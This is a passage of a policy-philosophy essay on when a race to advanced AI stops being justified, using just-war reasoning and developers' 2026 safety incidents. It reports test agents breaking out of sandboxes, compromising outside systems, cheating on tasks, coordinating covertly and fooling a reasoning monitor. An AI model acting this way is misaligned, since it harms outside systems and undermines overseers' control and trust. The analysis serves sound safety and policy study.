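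Looking only forward has another drawback when the other side can see it. Rodin lists moral hazard in peace negotiations among the dilemmas of ending wars. Moral hazard arises when people escape the consequences of their conduct and so have less reason to avoid it. An aggressor that has seized a province can offer peace on condition that it keeps half. Accepting may save thousands of lives, but it also shows other governments that aggression can be rewarded.

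Moellendorf adopts a remedy from Lazar's earlier work, under which no party may demand anything merely because of advantages it gained by fighting. Rodin objects that this would make meaningful negotiation impossible, because every settlement reflects what the armies have won. In an AI race, a rival that expects to be rewarded for slowing down has a reason to speed up first. That doesn't make an agreement wrong, but a purely forward-looking negotiator should count this against it, since encouraging rivals to speed up is also a future effect.

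### A danger survived

Wars kill people while they are being fought, but the main danger of racing is losing control of AI, which causes no deaths unless it happens. If there have been no deaths so far, x in Uzan's formula is multiplied by zero, and all four views imply that the whole original budget remains. A developer that has built five dangerous systems without disaster would have the same budget as before it built the first.

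To avoid this result, one has to hold that exposing people to danger is a cost even when nothing happens. That view has some plausibility, since a man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. But the stranger wakes up no worse off, and it would be odd to refuse him a necessary but slightly risky operation because he had unknowingly run a larger risk before. The past exposure is a reason to blame the man with the gun, but it is much less clear that it is also a reason against the next risk.

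The difference matters when the figures are close. In the earlier illustrative test for racing, the harm averted was 8 and the catastrophe, with its margin, weighed 150, so racing could add at most about 5.3 percentage points of risk. Suppose a developer has already added 4 points without catastrophe, and a final stage that adds 2 more would secure the whole benefit. If past exposure counts in full, only 1.3 points are left and the developer must stop. If it counts at 80 percent, about 2.1 points are left and the developer may narrowly go ahead. On the Prospect view, the final stage is well within the limit. The Addition view gives no further reason to continue, because there are no deaths to redeem.

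The Prospect answer awkwardly permits a developer that takes the first stage and survives to take the second, even though nobody could have justified the whole plan at the outset, because it added 6 points. The remedy is to judge the whole plan before starting. In this example the first stage secured nothing by itself, so a developer that foresaw the second should not have begun. Lazar similarly argues that, before the first attempt in a war, one should ask how many failures might follow and whether one would really stop.

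The problem of endless small steps is also worse for a race than for a war. If each generation of systems adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, each step looks modest, but the total chance over 50 generations is about 40 percent. Uzan's reply that long sequences are improbable works only if each step has a good chance of being the last. If each generation also has a 50 percent chance of ending the race safely, catastrophe comes first about 2 percent of the time. If that chance is 10 percent, catastrophe comes first about 9 percent of the time, and if it is 2 percent, about a third of the time. Only the first case, with a 50 percent chance of ending the race, stays within the 5.3 points that the illustrative test allows. So a defender of racing who looks only forward needs to explain what would end the race and how soon. It is a mistake to count the full benefit of beating the rival in favor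 of each new system while counting only that system's own share of the danger against it.

Surviving a danger can still be evidence that the systems were safer than people feared, but survival is also likely when the danger is serious. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each generation carries a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. After one generation passes without disaster, the probability that the risk is 1 percent rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent, and after ten it reaches about 72 percent. These figures hold only if every generation is equally dangerous. If later systems are more capable than earlier ones, a good record with the earlier ones is weaker evidence that the later ones are safe.

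A developer that starts safely also may not take extra risk later just because it is still under its limit. Moellendorf considers a war that is half over and has caused only 20 percent of the deaths allowed by its limit. If the second half is expected to cause about as many deaths as the first, a strategy that caused the other 80 percent would kill people unnecessarily, even though the total stayed within the limit. By the same reasoning, a developer that has reached the halfway point with 1 point of added risk may not add another 4 if 1 would be enough.

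A race might also kill people without ending in catastrophe, for example if a system causes a fatal accident. Those deaths would count as deaths in a war do, and the four views would disagree about them in the same way. Lazar adds that unlikely harms should use up less of the budget than foreseeable ones, and that deaths caused by incompetence should count mainly against those who caused them and less against the people they were trying to help. A careless developer's accident would therefore hardly weaken the public's claim to protection from a hostile rival, but it would be a good reason to doubt that this developer should provide that protection.

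### Money, a lead and a provoked rival

Money already spent is the simplest case. Suppose a finished project would be worth $100 billion, $90 billion has been spent, and finishing it would take another $20 billion. The ordinary advice about sunk costs implies that the owner should finish it, and the $90 billion is neither a reason to continue nor a reason to stop. McMahan's idea of redemption does not apply, because it concerns people who died for a cause. Quota could matter if a legislature had set a spending limit, but exceeding that limit would be a different wrong from endangering bystanders.

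Past spending makes the next system cheaper to build, and someone weighing only future costs and benefits should count that. But it doesn't obviously make the next system safer. Racing needs a lesser-evil justification because it is dangerous, so having already paid for the chips adds little to the case for continuing. Moellendorf notes that even a just war can be the wrong policy if its resources would do more good elsewhere, such as in relieving extreme poverty. The same applies to all future spending on a race.

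On the Prospect view, a lead gained through past costs matters only for what it can still do, though people naturally feel that slowing down would throw it away. A lead large enough to survive a slowdown weakens the case for racing on. Suppose that, because of its lead, a developer leaves its rival a 0.15 chance of winning if it stops now and a 0.10 chance if it keeps racing. In the illustrative figures, racing then averts an expected harm of only 2, which justifies about 1.3 points of added risk, down from 5.3. Under Quota, any harm done in gaining the lead would lower the justified risk further. If the lead would vanish within months of a pause, the justified risk stays closer to 5.3 points.

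Fabre's point about partial success applies to a developer that can no longer win outright. It may keep racing for a smaller gain, such as staying level with the rival, only if that gain would have justified starting the race at the same level of danger.

The four views are harder to apply to a rival that one's own racing provoked, because they concern how much past costs weigh and don't settle what follows from having caused the present threat. On a purely forward-looking view, the provoked rival is a danger like any other. When a country acquires a just cause for war through its own wrongdoing, Fabre considers who would benefit if it fought on. If the beneficiaries share responsibility for the original wrong, and innocent people would die to protect them, the country should stop, other things being equal. But protecting innocent people who never consented to the war can justify continuing.

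If the United States started the race without good reason, Fabre's reasoning counts against protecting Americans who backed it by endangering people elsewhere who had no say. But a Chinese victory might also subject people in Kenya or Brazil to foreign domination that they did nothing to bring about, so the same reasoning could favor continuing. Whether continuing would be for their sake depends on which danger is greater for them. They might reasonably prefer the dangers of the race, which nobody in Washington is offering to spare them, to foreign domination.

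If people can gain a justification by doing wrong, they may also do wrong on purpose. Fabre reports Rodin's answer that leaders who start an unjust war remain liable to punishment even if finishing it becomes right. That answer is weak for AI, because no court tries governments or companies for having started a race.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Philosophers who write about ending wars assume that someone survives to reconsider. As deaths mount, a government sees that it has reached its limit, and it stops or revises its forecasts. Uzan's duty to investigate begins when the original limit is reached. In a race to advanced AI, that moment may never come, because the first unmistakable sign that the risk was too high could be the catastrophe itself. A limit on deaths would then be useless, and developers would need one based on something they can observe beforehand, such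 as safety test results.

Wars also involve enemies who are liable to be killed, and McMahan can say that redeeming past losses justifies harming only them. But a race mostly endangers bystanders, including citizens of both sides. Both sides therefore share an interest in avoiding loss of control, while enemies in the middle of a war often share no such interest.

Stopping a war also differs from stopping a race to advanced AI. An army that leaves can expose local allies to massacre, so Moellendorf allows some delay in ending a war that should end. A developer can cancel its next training run without abandoning anyone in that way. The closest parallel is what the rival does afterwards. Moellendorf also argues that a country that must end a war with a just cause should keep pursuing that cause, as far as it can, by means that are still permissible. This principle carries over fairly well,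 since a developer that stopped racing because the danger had become too great could still guard its models against theft and press its government to negotiate with the rival.

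## The view that a developer's own failing safety ends the case

On one view, a developer loses its justification for racing if it finds that it cannot keep its own systems within the limits it has set for them. This holds even if its rival is as strong and hostile as ever, because people race to stop a hostile power from dominating the world, and a developer that can't control what it has built may beat its rival without protecting anyone from domination.

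### Winning without control

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading AI systems. This matters most in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Advocates of racing often expect such an explosion to turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. But development would then be at its fastest and least cautious, making it less likely that any government or company still controlled the systems.

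Rendall and colleagues add that a victorious state could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy, with itself at the top, but an AI that escaped control might take that place instead. This would be no better for someone who feared living under a foreign government that nobody could remove, and it could be much worse, because a dictatorship needs people to rule and an uncontrolled AI might not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary, although they leave this out of their comparison.

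The argument is stronger if racing itself makes control harder. The case that it does uses a toy model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its capability frontier (the level of capability it has reached) stays within its safety range (the level it can handle safely). Tests can warn a developer that it is about to leave the range, but the warning is useless unless the developer can then hold back, and holding back in a race puts it at a disadvantage. Much safety research consists of such tests, so racing lowers the value of that research.

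Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of systems. If a developer moves twice as fast, researchers might have six months instead of twelve to learn from one generation before a more capable one replaces it.

Defenders of racing reply that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and future systems may do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the dangers need social remedies, such as laws and agreements between governments, which take time however good the AI is. That is true, but it doesn't answer the argument about technical research. If AI systems came to do most of the safety research, a month in a race might advance safety more than a month outside it. Their better answer is that fierce competition gives a developer reason to put its people and its AI systems to work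 on capabilities instead of safety.

### When the argument succeeds

In the illustrative base case of the test set out earlier, racing averts an expected harm of 8 and risks one of 7.5.

If the racer's systems alone prove unsafe, the case for racing fails, as it did earlier when c1, the chance of losing control if one races, rose to 0.15. Other developers would be no more dangerous than before, so the racer could remove all of the extra danger by stopping.

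Safety may instead prove hard for everyone. If c0, the chance of losing control if one stops, also rises, from 0.03 to 0.12, the racer adds only three percentage points of danger. The harm risked falls to 4.5, and racing passes the test more easily than in the base case. Uncomfortably, worse news about safety has strengthened the case for racing, because the test counts only the danger that the racer could remove by stopping, and that danger has shrunk.

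So far the harm averted has stayed at 8. But if beating the rival has value only when one's own AI stays under control, part of that 8 disappears. Let u be the chance that a developer which wins the race then loses control. The test becomes

(1 − u) · (q0 − q1) · D > k · (c1 − c0) · X

If u is a quarter, racing averts 6 and still passes against 4.5. It stops passing when u reaches about 44 percent.

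A defender of racing can fairly object that this counts one failure twice. The right-hand side already includes the harm of losing control at its full value of 100. If an escaped AI replaces domination by a rival, which counts for 40, the world is worse off by 60, so counting the full 100 and also removing the 40 from the benefit overstates the loss. The adjustment is therefore an upper limit on how much the argument can reduce the benefit.

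This objection does not apply to a related point: the rival, too, can dominate the world only with an AI it controls. In the case where safety is hard for everyone, stopping is nine points more dangerous than before. Suppose all nine come from situations where the rival would have dominated the world but now loses control of its AI. Its chance of domination after a stop then falls from 0.30 to 0.21. If its chance during a race falls in the same proportion, from 0.10 to 0.07, racing averts only 5.6. Racing still passes, but by 1.1 instead of 3.5.

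| Case | Changed values | Harm averted | Harm risked, with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the racer is unsafe | c1 = 0.15 | 8 | 18 | fails |
| Safety is hard for everyone | c0 = 0.12, c1 = 0.15 | 8 | 4.5 | passes |
| The same, and the racer loses control in a quarter of its wins | u = 0.25 | 6 | 4.5 | passes |
| The same, but in half of its wins | u = 0.50 | 4 | 4.5 | fails |
| Safety is hard for everyone, so the rival dominates less often | q0 = 0.21, q1 = 0.07 | 5.6 | 4.5 | passes |

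The view is strongest in the extreme situation where nobody can control advanced AI. Then no rival can use it to dominate anyone, so racing prevents nothing, however bad the rival's rule would have been. In less extreme situations, a developer's own safety failures end its case for racing only if they are worse than what would happen without that developer.

### If the rival would be less careful

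The usual reply to this view is that a conscientious developer with serious safety problems should carry on, because otherwise a rival with worse problems would take the lead. Rendall and colleagues themselves describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone.

The reply depends on the rival's safety practices, which can't be inferred from its politics alone. A ruling party that wants to keep its power has reason to fear an AI it can't control. And if the rival is likely to lose control of its AI, the last row of the table also applies, because a careless rival is less likely to end up ruling the world.

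American developers also have a weaker claim to being the careful ones than they did a year ago. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have found models escaping the closed environments in which they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. These incidents don't show whether Chinese developers are better or worse, but they do mean that American developers need evidence to claim they are safer.

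Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, gave a different version of the reply. He argued that a healthy lead lets the leader "cash in" part of it when safety needs more work. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes China would not start a preventive war and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, and they see little sign of the latter. His argument also doesn't support a developer that keeps racing while its controls fail, because if a lead is valuable for the time it gives to safety work, failing safety is the reason to use that time.

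A developer that slows down can also reduce the danger from a careless rival by sharing solutions to safety problems. Rendall and colleagues recommend this even without an agreement, because no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the test, sharing safety solutions lowers c0, which makes stopping safer.

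Poor security weakens the reply further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that companies could not prevent well-resourced states from stealing their models. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and withstanding a determined attack by a leading state takes level five. If a developer builds more powerful systems than it can protect, the careless rival may end up with them.

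These answers don't settle every case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether one should race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless, though they think such certainty is unrealistic. If a developer did have that certainty, and the opponent really were more reckless, the second row of the table would describe the situation fairly well, and the developer could still have a case for racing even if its own safety were failing.

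### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents also hacked four other services.

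The agents were largely trying to cheat. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere. They also found unauthorised ways to communicate, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information for the group. The version of the test OpenAI was using did not reward this extra effort.

The order of events is worrying. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not grasp what it meant. They removed the known weaknesses and restarted the evaluations. By July 8, agents were back on the internet by another route, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to its own agents.

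On August 7 OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until the model had the safeguards OpenAI's safety policy required.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave a fuller account. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It had also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered all of its models' tool use. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing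 power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI did not conclude from the July intrusion that it should stop. It called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models had to stay ahead of their capabilities. It also predicted that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. That prediction supports the reply about less careful rivals, because it implies the danger would arrive even if OpenAI withdrew.

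### Anthropic's incidents and its delay

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking exercises, and in August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

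Anthropic at first described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now attribute the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

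Anthropic also responded by pausing part of its work. On August 31, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. Most of this work had resumed by then. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

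The August statement contains more damaging admissions about the spring. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Flawed environments that reward cheating are a major source of bad behaviour. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. It had also concluded in early April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and it later moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

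On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the company may extend it and that smaller-scale research continues.

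In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he does state a condition for stopping. He believes that safe AI is possible and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He therefore accepts that failing safety can end the case, but his condition is met only when the developer believes safe AI is impossible. A developer could have unsafe systems for years without reaching that belief. It would be more useful to know what evidence would change his mind.

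### What the incidents show about catastrophic risk

The incidents are strong evidence that the developers' controls were weaker than they thought. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its researchers also tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. According to a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident Anthropic had reported by then went undetected for roughly three months, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's own systems would have caught it.

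The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The Claude models worked alone, never tried to hide what they were doing and pursued only the exercise they had been given. They ran without the safeguards on released models, some of which would have blocked the attacks. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that a model like Mythos 5 is unlikely to cause a disaster in ordinary use.

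It would be a mistake to extend that reassurance to every developer or to later systems. OpenAI's agents coordinated and sought access that was useful for almost any purpose. Theorists of loss of control have long expected advanced systems to behave this way, because power and resources help with most goals. But these agents also got in one another's way, and a group that pursues access for a few days to cheat on a test is far from being able to resist correction indefinitely. The incidents make one step in the argument for catastrophe more credible but barely change the credibility of the later steps.

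This evidence cannot yet be converted into a value for c1. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The lower rate is encouraging, though Anthropic doubts how well the simulations predict real behaviour. Even an accurate figure would measure only one kind of misconduct in one kind of test, and nobody knows how often such misconduct in a far more capable system would lead to catastrophe.

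Developers' own ratings don't fill the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Risk Report covered the period to July 15, before Anthropic began the search that uncovered its incidents. In the illustrative base case, a very small rise in c1 ended the case for racing, and no one can tell from a rating like "low" whether a developer has crossed such a threshold.

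### What should count as failing safety

A usable standard has to rest on observable warning signs, and a single breach isn't enough to meet it. Developers set up hacking tests partly to find out what their models will do, and a developer that never finds any problems may not be looking for them.

A breach that recurs after a fix is different, because it suggests that the developer did not understand the problem. This happened at OpenAI in July, when it restarted its evaluations and agents escaped again within days. Software teams often need two attempts to repair something, so one recurrence should halt the affected work, not the whole programme. If the same kind of breach returned after a general overhaul, it would be reasonable to stop training more capable models until outside investigators could explain why.

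Loss of monitoring should count more heavily, because a developer that can't see what its systems are doing can't know how often they break their limits. The signs would be serious incidents discovered only by chance or by outsiders, and monitors that miss past incidents when researchers test them on the records. Both appeared at Anthropic in 2026. The loss was partial, though, because Anthropic also built monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour in its tests. A developer under pressure to win also has an obvious reason to trim monitoring that uses as much computing power as OpenAI's does.

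Another bad sign is capability growing faster than assurance, the work of checking that systems are safe. In the toy model, this means the frontier is approaching the edge of the safety range or has passed it. Outsiders could track this through routine figures, such as the share of training environments that reviewers have checked or the share of agents' work that monitors cover. Anthropic's spring backlog was an example, and its April freeze was a sensible response. A backlog that clears when the developer pauses isn't a deep failure of safety, but one that came back larger with each generation, despite pauses and extra staff, would be.

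Evidence of this kind ends the case for the developer concerned, but not necessarily for its country. If another American company kept its systems under better control, the lesser-evil argument could support that company's programme and count against the first one's. If every company showed the same signs, c0 would be high as well, and the case would again depend on how much danger one company could remove by stopping.

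Evidence that a developer's safety is failing is also a reason to slow down before it is a reason to stop development, since the developer can stop racing without closing. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that, even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. A developer that refused such a delay when its controls had just failed would have to argue that the six weeks matter more to the outcome than finding out why its controls failed.

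## What defenders of the race say would end it

Most people who defend the race never say what would end it. Amodei is unusual in promising to stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible. The others' reasons still imply conditions for stopping, because a claim about a rival's strength or a system's danger can turn out to be false.

### Staying ahead of China

Amodei first called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, and Trump rejected it the next day. Trump said of the American lead over China, "frankly I want to keep it that way", according to a news agency report carried by NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by the policy writer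 Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express.

Neither man says what would end the race. Trump talks of winning, but his stated aim is to keep a lead, which has no end point. While the United States is ahead, it has a lead to protect, and if China catches up, that is a reason to go faster. On this view, the only news about China's position that would favor stopping is that China had quit the race entirely.

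Other officials have given reasons that could in principle fail. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several. Vice President Vance warned that an American pause for safety might leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His worry is about a one-sided pause, so a pause that also bound China would remove it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. His argument is close to the lesser-evil test, and it would fail if the risks of imperfect alignment became the larger ones. But Hegseth presented the comparison as something "we must accept", which suggests he thought it was settled. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, and that was a good reason to compare the risks again.

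The administration has been less single-minded in practice. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, it restricts exports of the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. It has also held back from tougher action against chip smuggling, partly because China could restrict the rare earths that American weapons need. That worry is sensible, but a government that weighs its AI lead against its supply of rare earths believes that other things matter besides the lead, and it could weigh the lead against safety too.

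### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei (2026) wants both to slow down and to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting training.

Two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement, though people still took part in the work. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. He fears that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking computers and keeping control of them.

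He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the models of that period to learn how to control dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

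Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, for two reasons. Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if they escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. The first reason fits badly with the rest of the essay, which describes serious alignment failures at OpenAI and milder ones at Anthropic.

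Under the rule, the case for racing would end if China fell far enough behind that American companies could go as slowly as safety required. This is the most usable condition in either of his essays, because outsiders can estimate how far ahead the American companies are.

But the lead may not give him as much time as he wants. He puts it at six to twelve months and hopes for an extra year or two. He could make up the difference if the lead grew, or if Chinese developers also slowed down, perhaps because they had fewer new American models to copy. To widen the lead, he wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. NDTV reports that he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". That aim conflicts with his own rule, since every month spent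 on safety makes the lead smaller.

An agreement with China could also end the race. Sinha describes four levels of coordination in the September essay, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. In November, however, Amodei rejected a general halt, partly because he feared authoritarian states but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that safe AI is possible.

Those two reasons would remain even without a rival. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound everyone, and presumes that he would not. 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, also reports that Amodei, in a CBS interview on September 13, opposed a bill to ban superintelligence because under it people would never get the medical breakthroughs. If China agreed to stop and others could verify that it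 had, Amodei would lose his lesser-evil argument for haste but still have an argument for building AI.

### Who would decide that AI cannot be built safely

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would judge whether it can. TheZvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or why he would find out if he were wrong.

Amodei's general view of risk makes such a discovery unlikely. He thinks the danger depends on how developers build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Anyone who thinks this will tend to blame each incident on a lack of care, which can be fixed. After the incidents of 2026, he reasonably asked for more time, more safety staff and outside evaluators. But an incident at one company can't show that nobody could build AI safely, so it's hard to say what evidence would lead him to stop.

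The September essay proposes a better standard. According to 凤凰网's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), Amodei suggests that a company whose model crosses a dangerous threshold should have to show evidence that it is safe before going further. For example, if a model can break out of most common isolated environments, its developer should have to show that the model won't easily escape, take over large numbers of machines or carry out real attacks.

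Unlike the November promise, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to wait if nobody knows whether the model is safe. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their test environment in July, so the checkpoint could have applied to OpenAI immediately. The checkpoint would conflict with Amodei's rule about China, though, if a model failed the test when the American lead had run out. Under that rule, taken literally, the company would continue.

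Outside evaluators could be the judges. Amodei wants every leading developer to give a team from an organisation such as METR, which tests advanced models, the same sort of access an employee has. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He told CBS that they could also say what pace they could keep up with, which might help to set a speed limit.

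Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sinha replies that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they publish. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. TheZvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

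In November Amodei accepted much of this criticism. He now thinks self-regulation is not enough, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants regulators to be able to block training as well as release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety. This is a much better answer to who should decide, but the essay proposes no values for the thresholds. Until such a law exists, Anthropic judges itself, and Amodei describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

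Amodei's account of why Anthropic exists implies another condition. He thinks a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practices, so that the overall risk is lower than it would be without the company. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If the speed-up added more risk than the better practices removed, Anthropic would be making things worse and would lose its reason for being in the race. There is some evidence that Anthropic can influence other companies, since within a day of its promise to admit evaluators, OpenAI promised to admit them too. But nobody has measured how much Anthropic has accelerated its competitors, and Amodei doesn't explain how he weighed the two effects when he says the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

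Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the matching promise in a post: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). In August, OpenAI set out the principle that safety must stay ahead of capabilities, which implies that it should hold back if safety falls behind. Its training pause that month shows that the principle has had some effect, although OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

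Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Altman sees two major risks: losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. A developer that won the race with an unbeatable lead would have that kind of power, so Altman needs to explain who would restrain the winner.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Critics in Washington think slowing down would help China. Kumari describes Trump as arguing that the United States must not lose its lead. This is a strong objection to stopping while China continues, but a weaker one to Amodei's plan, which would let companies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. The plan would give China the lead only if companies misjudged the size of their own lead or could not speed up again in time. Either could happen, so a cautious company would keep some of its lead in reserve.

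The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the same plan a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI and shut China out of global governance, according to NDTV. It objects to the plan's chip controls and campaign against distillation, whereas Trump objects to the slowdown. The newspaper has a point, because Amodei does want China to stay behind.

A slowdown in China is one of the few things that could end the American case for racing. Sinha describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the likelihood that the prize exists. In one of the model's four situations, the leader would pause but the follower would sprint to overtake. Sinha thinks Amodei assumes this situation in his essay and tries to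 escape it with export controls. In the model, however, the situation ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply is cut.

If the model is right, evidence of danger is worth sharing with Beijing. Sinha counts three paragraphs in the essay on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data. The American government has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, and Amodei applauded the agreement. Sinha also notes that slogans such as Trump's imply that the winner gains the largest possible advantage, which leaves the least room for a rational agreement.

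*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, makes a related complaint about Amodei's language. The writer doubts that China will come to the negotiating table when Amodei calls it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperating with them, but the writer acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders. Beijing's view of its own interests probably affects its willingness to negotiate more than Amodei's language does.

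### What would follow a win

The race could seemingly end without an agreement if the United States won it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes, and criticises, a common American view that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, because it will use that advantage strategically. Trump's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, which, as Arbel and Tokson point out, had an obvious finish in planting a flag on the Moon.

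In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. China's leaders would then know that AGI is possible and have every reason to hurry. During that year, the United States could hack Chinese AI programmes, bomb them, share the technology in exchange for peace, or do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options and thinks it would probably choose an easier stopgap. In that case, the lead would have made China race without preventing it from getting AGI.

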